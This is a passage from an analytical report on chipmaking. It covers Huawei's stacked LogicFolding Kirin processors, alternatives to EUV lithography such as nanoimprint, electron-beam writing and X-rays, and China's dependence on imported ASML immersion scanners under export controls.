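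Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. Measuring the gate pitch on each die would settle the question. The attribution is plausible because He Tingbo's May paper mentions bonding wafers from different processes, which would also make good use of SMIC's older production lines. But if the attribution is right, the chip's density gain did not come from two layers of SMIC's best process.

The photographs also leave unclear how much logic Huawei has folded, a question Downing (2026) asked in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. He Tingbo describes a method that lets designers place each gate in a single path on either die, as if the bond were another wiring layer. A chip with one logic die and one cache die seems more like AMD's 3D V-Cache, which adds a separate cache die to a processor.

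The Kirin lies between the two. AMD's extra die enlarges the processor's biggest and slowest cache. In the Kirin, Huawei also puts the small caches that a core uses constantly on the lower die, directly beneath the circuits that read and write them, and it divides the graphics and neural processors in a similar way. A core may need data from its smallest cache every few clock cycles, so moving that cache to another die requires very short, dense connections. Huawei has therefore folded some important paths, but most of the logic gates still seem to be in one layer.

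The density figure supports the same conclusion. By Huawei's formula, two full layers of N+3 logic would give about 308 million transistors per square millimetre. The chip's 238 million is a little over halfway between the densities of one layer and two. He Tingbo calls the design "deliberately conservative".

Folding more of the logic would require better design software. Most existing tools arrange circuits on one surface, but full folding means placing each gate on either die and checking the timing across the bond. The two wafers also vary independently, so transistors on one may be slightly faster than those on the other. This makes it harder to deliver the clock signal to both dies at the right moment.

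### Why the density figures are not comparable

Huawei's density figures differ from a foundry's in two ways, and the first has nothing to do with stacking. Huawei puts the flat Kirin 9030 at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, instead of 113.4 million, because it uses the formula

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

With a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, Huawei's formula gives 154 million transistors per square millimeter. The formula assumes that every gate position in a cell holds two working transistors, but real cells need dummy gates between them. For example, a NAND2 gate has four transistors in a space three gate pitches wide, where Huawei's formula would count six. The usual weighted formula accounts for this and gives a result 27% lower.

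The second difference is that Huawei divides the number of transistors on both dies by the area of only one. That is a reasonable way to describe how much circuitry fits into a phone, but it doesn't measure how densely SMIC can print transistors. If Huawei divided by the area of both dies, the new chip's density would fall from 238 million to 119 million, which is less than the 155 million Huawei gives for the Kirin 9030.

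The next table converts Huawei's figures to the usual weighted formula, still counting both layers over one footprint. Ahmad and Wagner made the conversions for 2030 and 2031, and the one for the Kirin 9050 Pro uses the same ratio.

| Chip or process | Huawei's formula (MTr/mm²) | Weighted formula (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030, one layer | 155 | 113 |
| Kirin 9050 Pro, two layers | 238 | about 174 |
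| TSMC N3P, one layer | | 224 |
| Huawei's plan for 2030 | 292 | 215 |
| Huawei's plan for 2031 | 400 | 295 |
| AMD MI450X, two layers, 2026 | | 460 |

Even with two stacked dies, the Kirin 9050 Pro has fewer transistors per square millimetre of footprint than a single die made on TSMC's N3P process. AMD's MI450X, an AI chip, stacks a die made on TSMC's newer N2 process on top of an N3P die. Its transistor density, measured the same way, is already well above Huawei's target for 2031.

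Extra silicon also costs money. TechSoda reports that the folded processor core has 62.5% of its predecessor's footprint, compared with 50% for a perfect fold. If the core fills its footprint on both dies, it uses 25% more silicon than the flat version. Bonding the dies adds to the cost.

### Yield, and why phones come first

Defects are a bigger problem for stacks, because both dies have to work. If a factory bonds dies without knowing which ones are good, the yield of the stack is the product of the two dies' yields. Epoch AI applies this to the phone die and the 800 mm² AI die from its example of how yield falls with size. The stack counts in the table assume 460 small dies or 65 large ones per wafer and ignore bonding losses.

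| | Phone die, 137 mm² | AI die, 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of one die | 70% | 12% |
| Yield of a stack of two untested dies | 49% | about 1% |
| Working stacks from two wafers, untested | about 225 | about 1 |
| Working stacks from two wafers, if only good dies are bonded | about 320 | about 8 |

The 1% figure depends heavily on the assumed defect density. Epoch AI's example implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre, slightly worse than the published estimates for SMIC's N+2 process. At 0.14, the middle of those estimates, a third of the large dies and about 11% of the untested stacks would work. A designer could also stack smaller dies. A stack of two untested 400 mm² dies would have the same yield as a single 800 mm² die, because it contains the same area of silicon.

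Testing before bonding helps large dies most. In Epoch AI's example, it would raise the output of phone stacks by about 40% and that of AI stacks by a factor of eight. But a factory can fully use the test results only if it cuts up at least one of the wafers and places good dies individually. Huawei bonds whole wafers instead, so each die is joined to the one opposite it, whether or not that die works. He Tingbo says that machines for placing single dies are accurate only to about a micrometre, which is too coarse for such small pads. Whole-wafer bonding also requires dies of equal size, and Kurnal's photographs show that the dies are the same size.

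A factory that bonds whole wafers can still test them first, then reject the worst or pair wafers whose good dies line up. Testing is harder on a folded chip, because test needles can damage the extremely flat surface required for bonding, and half of a divided circuit may do nothing useful on its own.

Cache is easier to test and repair than logic. Built-in circuits can check it separately, and designers usually include spare rows to replace faulty ones. At Epoch AI's defect density, about 73% of 121 mm² logic dies would work. If repairs raised the yield of the cache dies to 95%, about 69% of the stacks would work, roughly the same yield as the flat Kirin 9030. This may be one reason Huawei put so much cache on the lower die.

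The May paper gives a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy", but this appears to refer to the vertical connections, not the finished chips. The paper reports that fewer than 100 in a million of the vertical connections that pass through a die fail, and that spares repair 99.9% of the failures. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 such connections in the Kirin. At these rates, up to eight might fail in each chip, but repairs would leave a fault in fewer than one chip in 100. These figures don't cover defects in the transistors and wires.

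The yield of the complete chip is unknown. IT之家 cites an analyst who thinks it may still be low, because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive Mate 90 phones. That is weak evidence, since companies often reserve a new chip for expensive models even when yields are good. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, says more phones will use folded chips, according to 凤凰网科技. If Huawei used them in cheaper models, that would be better evidence that the yield is acceptable.

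Besides having small dies, phones are useful for learning because Huawei sells tens of millions a year, which gives its engineers many wafers to study.

### Heat and power delivery

Heat from one die in a stack has to pass through the other to escape. He Tingbo says the lower die runs a few degrees warmer than the upper one, and that designers put the hottest circuits where they can cool most easily. Having the logic on top and the cache below fits that practice, since cache usually gives off less heat.

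A chip that uses less power can still run hotter if the heat is concentrated in a smaller area. The Kirin's signal processor uses 25% less power than before, but its footprint shrank by 40%, so it produces about a quarter more heat per square millimetre. Huawei says its 2027 version fixes this. At full speed, the main blocks of the Kirin 9050 Pro also produce more heat per square millimetre than those of the flat chip. This matters less in a phone, which seldom runs at full speed for long, than it would in an AI chip.

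Power enters the stack from below, and part of it reaches the upper die through copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are the 80,000 connections that Geekerwan counted. Designers have to keep the space around them clear, which takes up about 8% of the lower die's usable area, according to Bùi. Each die also needs its own network of power wires. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (2026) models stacked chips this way because factories make the two dies separately.

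AI chips need far more current than phone processors. A phone processor that draws 10 watts at 0.9 volts needs about 11 amperes. An 800 mm² AI stack that draws 400 watts at 0.8 volts would need 500 amperes, about seven times as much per square millimetre of footprint. The stack would need more or thicker vias, which would leave less space for circuits on the lower die. He Tingbo proposes bringing power in from the back of the die and converting the voltage inside the package, but SMIC does not yet have a process with power wiring on the back.

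### The tools for stacking

China has better access to bonding equipment than to lithography machines. According to Epoch AI, export controls do not cover the machines that bond whole wafers or most of the machines that check the alignment. The main supplier of the wafer-bonding machines is the Austrian company EV Group. China's YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make memory chips, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

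Sources disagree about whether export controls cover the machines that place single dies. B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, told TechSoda that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control them, and that Huawei chose whole-wafer bonding for this reason. Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei more likely chose whole-wafer bonding for its accuracy, and Chinese companies could still buy the machines for large AI dies, where testing each die before bonding matters most.

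The controls have more effect on taller stacks. With three or more layers, signals and power have to pass through every middle die, which requires more through-silicon vias. The United States restricts some of the machines that etch the vias and the machines that fill them with metal.

### The plan for AI chips

Huawei expects its high-end chips to reach a density equivalent to a "1.4 nm" process by 2031, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Tau Scaling Law* (2026). Processes of that class, such as Intel's 14A and TSMC's A14, should be ready for production from 2028 (heise, *Chip lithography*). Huawei's comparison covers only the number of transistors over a given footprint. Epoch AI expects a stacked chip of that density to be less energy-efficient than a flat 1.4 nm chip, with lower yield and higher cost.

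The plan also needs more than two full layers of N+3, which by Huawei's formula would reach 308 million transistors per square millimetre, short of the 2031 target of 400 million. Three layers of N+3 would reach up to 462 million. With Ahmad and Wagner's projected dimensions, two layers of N+4 would reach about 374 million and two of N+5 about 444 million. Huawei would therefore need either a third layer or a process that SMIC has yet to develop, unless China obtains EUV by then.

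Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its Ascend AI chips until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Until then, it will keep improving the method on phone processors, which won't test everything an AI chip needs, particularly its connections to memory. Computing power grows with a die's area, but in today's AI packages the connections to high-bandwidth memory run along the die's edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area but only doubles its edge. Stacking logic on logic makes the shortage of connections worse, so He Tingbo also wants to bond memory directly to the face of the logic die.

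Other companies can stack dies too. Downing says Bloomberg has reported that Qualcomm will license Huawei's LogicFolding patents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman chips to stack two dies in 2028, two years before the first folded Ascend. If both dies use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, the stack would have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with about 137 million for the flat Ascend 970 due that year. Nvidia might use an older process for the lower die, as AMD does. If that die used N3P, the stack would still have about 470 million, more than twice the 215 million that Huawei's phone roadmap implies for 2030.

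## Nanoimprint, electron beams, X-rays and two-dimensional materials

Stacking puts more transistors over each square millimetre, but DUV multi-patterning still has to print the finest lines on each die. Several companies are developing other ways to make fine patterns without EUV. The most mature is nanoimprint, in which a machine stamps the pattern into the resist. Canon has sold such a machine since 2023, and memory makers have been testing it. Electron beams and self-assembling polymers can also make very fine lines, and a start-up says its X-ray machine can too, but none of these three is close to replacing scanners in chip factories.

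### Stamping a pattern into resist

Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*, describe how Canon's machine, the FPA-1200NZ2C, makes each imprint:

1. An inkjet printer inside the machine places droplets of liquid resist on a rectangle of the wafer measuring 26 by 33 mm.
2. The machine lowers a transparent template with the pattern cut into its surface. Gas pressure bows the template by about 10 micrometres so that its centre touches first and pushes excess liquid outwards. The liquid then flows into the grooves.
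3. The machine shifts the template slightly to line it up with the layers already on the wafer, and a flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist.
4. The machine lifts the template and moves on to the next rectangle.

Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds. A wafer has room for roughly 100 imprints, counting partial ones at the edge, and other tasks add about 10% to the time. One cell of the machine therefore takes a little under two and a half minutes per wafer and can process 25 wafers an hour. Canon sells the machine as a set of four cells, which together can process 100 an hour.

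The fineness of the pattern depends on the template, not on the wavelength of the light, which only hardens the resist. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* product page gives a minimum line width of 14 nm. Canon equates this with a 5 nm process and expects to reach 10 nm with better templates. With equal gaps, 14 nm lines would repeat every 28 nm, closer together than the wires SMIC needs quadruple patterning to make, which repeat every 32.5 nm. Nanoimprint would make them in one step.

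Published results for chip wiring are coarser. *微細加工・ヘテロ集積* (2026), a review by Japan's science agency JST, reports that Canon and the research institute AIST have made wiring with a half-pitch between 20 and 30 nm. The memory maker Kioxia has made wiring with a half-pitch between 40 and 50 nm, using a template that forms the wires and the connections beneath them in one imprint. A scanner would need separate exposures for the two layers.

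Nanoimprint templates are hard to make because their features have to be the same size as those in the finished pattern. A scanner shrinks the image on its mask by a factor of four, so the mask's features can be four times larger. For nanoimprint, an electron-beam machine writes a full-size master, and the supplier stamps copies from it for the factory. The Japanese company Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) has made a template with 10 nm lines and aims to start mass production in 2027.

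JST expects templates this fine to require double patterning. But the supplier would do it only once for each master template, whereas SMIC has to do it on every wafer.

### Defects and worn templates

Some defects occur at random, when resist fails to fill a groove or a thin feature collapses. In *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, a talk for Canon's nanoimprint subsidiary, Resnick (2026) reported at most 0.03 random defects per square centimetre over five months. The test pattern had lines 20 to 30 nm wide. Resnick considers this good enough for mass-producing flash memory, which has spare cells to replace faulty ones. JST cites tests with tight particle control that achieved fewer than 0.01 defects per square centimetre, its benchmark for logic chips.

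These figures cover a single layer. If a factory imprinted ten layers and every defect broke a circuit, 0.03 defects per cm² per layer would reduce the yield of a 137 mm² phone die to 66% and that of an 800 mm² AI die to 9%, before counting any other defects. At 0.01, the yields would be 87% and 45%.

Other defects repeat in every imprint after the template is damaged, which can happen when a hard particle caught under it breaks off part of the pattern. The largest AI dies fill almost the whole rectangle printed by each imprint, so one broken feature could ruin every such die on the wafer. Six phone dies fit in the same rectangle, so the same break would ruin only one die in six.

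Two estimates of how long a template lasts differ by a factor of about 40. Koch and Patel put it at about 50 wafers, based on reports from customers, compared with well over 100,000 for a photomask. Resnick gives 80 lots, which is 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. The estimates may use different standards for when a template is worn out. Resnick's slide lists a rise of 0.1 defects per square centimetre beside the 80 lots, apparently as the limit. If damage builds up steadily, a logic manufacturer that could accept a rise of only 0.01 would have to change the template after 200 wafers.

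If each template lasts for 50 wafers, a cell would need a new template every two hours. Canon's copying machine has a target of four templates an hour, enough to supply eight cells, so making the copies looks feasible, but inspecting them is harder. Koch and Patel say that inspecting a template takes about as long as the factory can use it, so each four-cell machine would need four inspection tools. Resnick acknowledges that electron-beam inspection is too slow and that optical inspection can't resolve fine enough detail. A factory could inspect only the master and a few copies, but it would risk missing damage that ruins many wafers.

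### Overlay and cost

Nanoimprint also has to place each pattern accurately on the ones below. Canon's machine detects marks on the wafer through the template, squeezes the template's edges with 16 small actuators, and warms parts of it with a laser so that they expand. Canon promises an overlay error of 4 nm or less. In the tests Resnick presented, which seem to date from 2021, the error averaged 2.4 nm when printing over layers made with an immersion scanner, although the largest error exceeded 6 nm.

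For critical layers in DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the allowed error is 15 to 20% of the half-pitch, according to Shudo, Torii and colleagues (2024) in *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing*. The same rule would allow an error of 2.4 to 3.3 nm for SMIC's finest wires. Canon's test results would just meet that limit, but its promised 4 nm would not.

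Users and analysts disagree about whether this is good enough. SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own* quotes a speaker from Micron, another memory maker, as saying that nanoimprint can already meet the general overlay requirements at the tightest pitch. Koch and Patel think the error is about four times too large for advanced chips. They add that Canon's machine reads marks only at the corners of each rectangle, while ASML's scanners read about ten times as many marks across the wafer. ASML specifies overlay of roughly 1 to 2.5 nm for its immersion scanners, depending on the model.

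Nanoimprint's main attraction is its low cost. Koch and Patel estimate that a four-cell machine costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, which can process up to 220 wafers an hour. The machine cost per wafer would then be about a quarter of EUV's. Canon also claims that nanoimprint uses 90% less power. But these comparisons leave out the cost of making and inspecting the templates, which could cancel much of the saving.

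### Who uses nanoimprint

Canon installed one of these machines at the Yokkaichi plant of Toshiba Memory, now Kioxia, in July 2017, and called this a significant step towards mass production (Canon, 2017). More than nine years later, Kioxia has not announced any mass production with nanoimprint. In September 2024 Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a chip research consortium (Canon, 2024). Canon aims to sell 10 to 20 a year within a few years (van Gerven, 2025, *Nanoimprint lithography won’t compete with EUV anytime soon*).

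Koch and Patel quote slides from Kioxia's and Micron's conference talks that call defects "the biggest weakness for nanoimprint" and list template cost and lifetime as challenges. These criticisms carry weight because both companies would benefit from a cheaper alternative to EUV. No foundry has committed to using nanoimprint in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps*, which suggests that the first uses in logic chips will be layers with looser requirements.

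China has its own nanoimprint company, Prinano. TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025) reports that it delivered a machine to a Chinese maker of specialty chips in August 2025 and claimed line widths below 10 nm. In June 2026 Prinano said it had validated mass production of photonic chips on 200 mm wafers without DUV, at a tenth of the usual cost (Liu, 2026, *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*). Photonic chips guide light through channels typically hundreds of nanometres wide and have few layers to align, so success with them is weak evidence that Prinano could make processors.

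A Chinese factory might also try to get Canon's machine. US export controls cover it, and Japan probably restricts it too. But Koch and Patel argue that Japan's rules don't prohibit re-export, so a buyer in another country could ship one to China. They think SMIC or Huawei might find the machine worth trying despite the defects, because neither company has a good alternative.

### Writing with electron beams

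An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly on the resist, switching a narrow beam on and off as it moves across the wafer. It needs no mask, and it can draw finer lines than any scanner. Resnick reports that the masters for Canon's templates, which are drawn by electron beam, have lines about 20 nm wide that vary in width by about 0.3 nm, with a placement accuracy of about 1 nm.

The problem is time. Resist needs a certain electric charge per unit area, so

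time = dose × area / current

A typical electron-beam dose is 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Exposing all 707 square centimetres of a 300 mm wafer at that dose takes about 0.021 coulombs, or nearly six hours at a current of one microampere. A pattern covering half the wafer would take half as long. But a beam narrow enough for the finest lines may carry only about a nanoampere, and at that current the full wafer would take eight months.

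An immersion scanner can expose up to 330 wafers an hour, or one every 11 seconds. An electron-beam machine would need a total current of about 1.9 milliamperes to match that rate. Putting that much current into one beam would blur the pattern, because electrons repel each other, so designers split it among many beams and have to control each one. If the wafer is divided into 5 nm squares, the machine would need about 260 trillion on-or-off instructions a second, one for each square.

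A more sensitive resist would save time but make the pattern less even. At 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, a 10 nm square receives about 190 electrons on average, and chance alone makes that number vary by about 7%. With a quarter of the dose, the variation would double.

Machines with more than 250,000 electron beams already write photomasks, but Koch and Patel say one mask takes at least eight hours. A wafer has about five times the area of a mask's pattern, so writing one layer at the same rate would take around 40 hours. A wafer might go somewhat faster because mask makers use higher doses. The Dutch company Mapper Lithography tried to build a many-beam machine for chip production but went bankrupt in 2018.

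A Russian start-up now promises to expose a wafer in five minutes, or 12 an hour. According to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*, it has built and tested what it calls a multicathode, presumably the source of the beams, but not the complete machine. It plans to build a prototype within three years.

Electron beams could be more useful for cutting lines that another method has printed. If the cuts cover 5% of the wafer, the writing time at one microampere falls from six hours to about 18 minutes. That might suit small batches of expensive chips, but a factory that processes tens of thousands of wafers a month would need a great many machines.

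### Polymers that form their own lines

Directed self-assembly uses a material whose molecules are two different polymer chains joined end to end. The two chains repel each other but can't move far apart because they are joined, so when the factory heats a thin film of the material, they separate into narrow alternating stripes. The length of the chains sets the pitch of the stripes. An etch then removes one kind of stripe and leaves the other as a mask.

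Left alone, the stripes curl like a fingerprint. To straighten them, the factory first uses a scanner to print guide lines spaced at a multiple of the stripes' natural pitch. Researchers at the Belgian institute imec and elsewhere have printed guides 84 nm apart and obtained lines 28 nm apart. An immersion scanner can print those guides in one exposure, so using the polymer gives roughly the same result as SAQP in fewer steps.

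But self-assembly can't replace lithography, because the polymer only makes one repeating pattern at one pitch. A scanner or another tool still has to set where the pattern starts, and then cut the lines into separate wires. The overlay for those cuts has to be as accurate as it is in SAQP. The polymer can also form its own kind of defect, in which two lines merge or one line ends early. Chipmakers have been reluctant to risk these defects when they have other ways to make regular lines.

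Self-assembly can also repair a printed pattern. The polymer tends to smooth rough edges on the guide lines because its natural pitch is so regular. In principle, nanoimprint could make the guide lines instead of a scanner, and *Nanoimprint lithography performance* (Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues, 2024) discusses a method that combines nanoimprint with self-assembly.

### X-rays and Substrate

X-rays have even shorter wavelengths than EUV, so diffraction blurs the image less. They are difficult to focus, however, because they pass through or are absorbed by most materials, and mirrors reflect them well only at shallow angles. Companies that tried X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s mostly avoided focusing altogether. They held a full-size mask just above the wafer and shone X-rays through it. The finest feature this can print is roughly

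feature size = √(wavelength × gap)

At a wavelength of 1 nm, printing 12 nm features would require a gap of only about 150 nm between the mask and the wafer. The mask would also have to be as fine as a nanoimprint template.

Very short wavelengths also make random errors worse. A 1 nm photon carries 13.5 times as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same energy dose contains 13.5 times fewer photons. The relative random variation in their number is almost four times as large.

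Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had developed an X-ray machine that uses a particle accelerator as its light source. According to The Edge Singapore, the company claims to print 12 nm features, comparable to those from ASML's High NA machines, but is withholding technical details. Its founder, James Proud, said it was repeatedly printing "very beautiful and tiny things" by early 2024, after adjusting the air conditioning to stop vibrations (IO+'s *Substrate emerges from stealth to take on ASML and TSMC*).

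Substrate has demonstrated its technology at US national laboratories and released images of the results, but Reuters could not independently verify them, according to Particle News' *Substrate touts X-ray lithography breakthrough after $100 million raise*. Even if accurate, the images show only that the machine can print small features. No outsider has published measurements of how well it aligns layers, how many defects it makes or how many wafers it can process in an hour, which a factory would also need to know.

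Substrate has raised $100 million and plans to run its own chip factories. *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that it wants to cut the cost of an advanced wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade. *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025) was scornful of the press coverage because the company had no product for sale. The schedule looks very optimistic. ASML took decades to develop EUV, and Substrate would have to build a new machine and a working chip process at the same time.

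Another American start-up, Inversion Semiconductor, wants to use a laser-driven accelerator to produce light with a shorter wavelength than EUV. Its laser alone is about 30 metres long, and the company says it is years away from a test machine, according to 凤凰网科技's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026).

### Two-dimensional semiconductors

Two-dimensional semiconductors are new materials for transistors, not a way of printing chips. A transistor's gate controls the current through a strip of semiconductor called the channel. When the gate is very short, current can leak through the parts of the channel that the gate controls least. A thinner channel reduces this leakage, but silicon conducts poorly once it is a few nanometres thick. A single layer of molybdenum disulphide is three atoms thick, or about 0.7 nm, and still conducts reasonably well.

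The Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei, also called Shanghai AtomIC Technology, unveiled a pilot line for chips made from two-dimensional materials on 9 July 2026. The line uses 200 mm wafers and covers every stage from preparing the material to finishing the chip, according to Jiang (2026, *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips*). A company executive expects it to develop 5 nm-equivalent chips without EUV by 2029. The company is accepting designs for small batches (Li, 2026, *China launches first 8-inch 2D chip line to bypass EUV limits*).

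Its current technology is far from that target. The design kit it offers customers is for a 500 nm process, a size that silicon factories reached in the early 1990s. It plans to reach 90 nm by the end of 2026, 28 nm in 2027 and 5 nm in 2029, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026). The most complex chip from this line of research is a simple processor with 5,900 transistors, compared with billions in a modern phone processor. A Fudan University team that included Yuanjiwei's founder, Bao Wenzhong, presented it in 2025.

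A new channel material does not by itself make a chip denser, because the factory still has to print the gates, contacts and wires. If better leakage control let SMIC shorten its gates by 8 nm and reduce the gate pitch from 57 to 49 nm, cells would become 14% narrower, and double patterning could still print the gates. But the wires would be no finer, and some would have to fit into less space. To match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, Yuanjiwei would need wires about 30 nm apart, which would require EUV, quadruple patterning or one of the unproven methods. Its 200 mm wafers are another obstacle, because ASML makes its immersion scanners for 300 mm wafers.

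Yuanjiwei may instead mean "equivalent" in speed or power consumption. Two-dimensional materials could help with either, and may also make it easier to build several layers of transistors on one wafer, since some can be deposited at fairly low temperatures. But the company would first have to grow the material evenly over whole wafers and connect metal to it without adding too much resistance.

In the table, "Shown" covers test results and machines in use, and "Claimed or planned" covers specifications and targets that outsiders have not confirmed. The hourly rates for scanners and nanoimprint are maximum ratings, and real output is lower.

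| Method | Resolution | Overlay | Wafers per hour | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion, for comparison | Shown: 40 nm half-pitch in one exposure | Specified: about 1 to 2.5 nm | Rated: 330 | Mass production |
| Nanoimprint | Shown: wiring at 20 to 30 nm half-pitch. Claimed or planned: 14 nm lines, later 10 nm | Shown: 2.4 nm average in Canon's tests. Specified: 4 nm | Rated: 100 with four cells | Trials by memory makers; photonic chips in China |
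| Electron-beam writing | Shown: lines of about 20 nm on templates | Shown: about 1 nm placement on templates | Calculated: 0.17 at one microampere. Claimed or planned: 12 (Russian start-up) | Masks, templates and research |
| Directed self-assembly | Shown: 14 nm half-pitch, from printed guides | Depends on the tool that prints the guides and cuts | Depends on the same tool | Research |
| X-rays (Substrate) | Claimed or planned: 12 nm features | No independent measurement | No independent measurement | Demonstrations; low-cost wafers planned by about 2030 |
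| Two-dimensional semiconductors (Yuanjiwei) | Shown: 500 nm process. Claimed or planned: 5 nm-equivalent by 2029 | Depends on the lithography used | No published figure | Pilot line, small batches |

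## China's own lithography machines

None of these methods is ready to replace scanners, so for now China's supply of advanced chips depends on DUV immersion machines, nearly all of them from ASML. A state-owned company in Shanghai delivered its first immersion scanners in 2026, and chipmakers are now testing them. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype that produces EUV light, but it is much further from making chips.

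### How many scanners a factory needs

Multi-patterning takes up a lot of scanner time. A wiring layer made by SAQP with two cut masks goes through the scanner three times, for example, while a coarser layer goes through once. The number of scanners a factory needs is

scanners = (wafers per month × passes per wafer) / (wafers per hour × share of time running × 730)

where 730 is the number of hours in a month.

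A factory that starts 60,000 wafers a month and sends each one through an immersion scanner 50 times would need 3 million passes a month. SMIC doesn't publish its number of passes, but SemiAnalysis estimated about 40 critical layers for N+2, and N+3 probably needs more. ASML's best immersion scanners can process 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, but older models are slower and no scanner runs all the time. At 250 wafers an hour for 70% of the time, one scanner would make about 128,000 passes a month, so the factory would need 24 scanners.

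The table shows how the answer changes with other speeds and running times. Apart from the 330, these are assumptions.

| Scanner | Wafers per hour | Share of time running | Passes per month | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's best, at full speed | 330 | 90% | 217,000 | 14 |
| Older ASML model | 250 | 70% | 128,000 | 24 |
| The same model, badly maintained | 250 | 50% | 91,000 | 33 |
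| Domestic scanner, moderately slow | 150 | 60% | 66,000 | 46 |
| Domestic scanner, very slow | 100 | 50% | 36,500 | 83 |

These figures hold only if every pass succeeds. If a pattern is misaligned, the factory can wash off the resist and print it again, which uses more scanner time, but it can't correct the error once it has etched the pattern.

### The imported scanners

Every chip from companies like Huawei, and every unit of HBM, depends on ASML's immersion scanners, according to Ball's (2025) written testimony to the US House of Representatives. China bought most of its scanners recently. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP based partly on the toolmakers' own data, gives China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold each year. ASML sold 81 immersion scanners worldwide in 2022 and 125 in 2023. It shipped 129 in 2024, according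 to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

| Year | China's share | Approximate number of scanners |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 21 |
| 2023 | 45% | 56 |
| 2024 | 70% | 90 |

That makes about 167 scanners in three years. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The two totals agree well if the 180 covers only immersion machines. ASML's head in China said the country had almost 1,400 of the company's machines, according to TMTPost (2023), but that count isn't limited to immersion scanners.

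Chinese buyers responded to export controls by switching to an older model. In January 2024, ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) announced that the Dutch government had withdrawn part of ASML's licence to ship two of its newest immersion models. Chinese orders for those models fell to zero in 2024, but orders for the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm chips, nearly tripled, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

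Purchases have since slowed. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales by value in 2024 and 33% in 2025. In 2025, ASML had forecast a share of around 20% for that year, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) gives 19% for the first quarter of 2026 and 14% for the second.

The scanners already in China could support far more 7 nm production than SMIC has achieved. At the rate in the example, the 90 bought in 2024 alone could process about 230,000 wafers a month. SMIC was processing only about 20,000 a month at 7 nm late that year, because it lacked other equipment, according to CSIS's sources. This counts against the AI Futures Project's argument that without good domestic scanners, China can expand 7 nm production only by importing more scanners.

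Most of these scanners are probably making memory and older kinds of chip, so moving them to advanced production would reduce China's output of both. Export rules have also been stricter for advanced factories than for others. Ball says that once machines are in China, companies stockpile them or divert them to more advanced production.

### Parts and servicing

An existing scanner is useful only as long as someone can maintain it. ASML services its machines in China and has a repair centre in Beijing. If Chinese factories lost that support and their scanners ran 50% of the time instead of 70%, output would fall by 29%. Yield would probably fall too, since overlay would get worse.

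The MATCH Act could bring this about, because its ban on sales and servicing would cover SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese factories have been preparing by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market. They could also take parts from scanners they can spare. Output from a large fleet might therefore decline over years instead of stopping at once.

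Supporters of the bill have attached it to the annual US defence bill. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress could vote that week. A day earlier, however, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the bill was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

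The House Select Committee on the CCP wants controls on the older immersion models to cover the whole of China, because rules aimed at particular companies are easy to get around. It also wants to restrict exports of components that Chinese toolmakers need.

One objection to controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers a reason to accept worse domestic machines. That has already happened with other equipment. Most of China's leading chipmakers have switched to local tools wherever possible, according to Nikkei Asia, and the combined revenue of the country's five largest toolmakers rose almost sixfold from 2019 to 2024. But a servicing ban would hurt chipmakers soon, while domestic scanners are still scarce, so the objection matters more for the 2030s than for the next few years.

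### The domestic immersion scanner

China's oldest scanner maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), has had little success with chip factories since its founding in 2002. It has mostly sold machines for packaging chips. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year at a customer's factory. SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but according to Tom's Hardware, no factory has used it.

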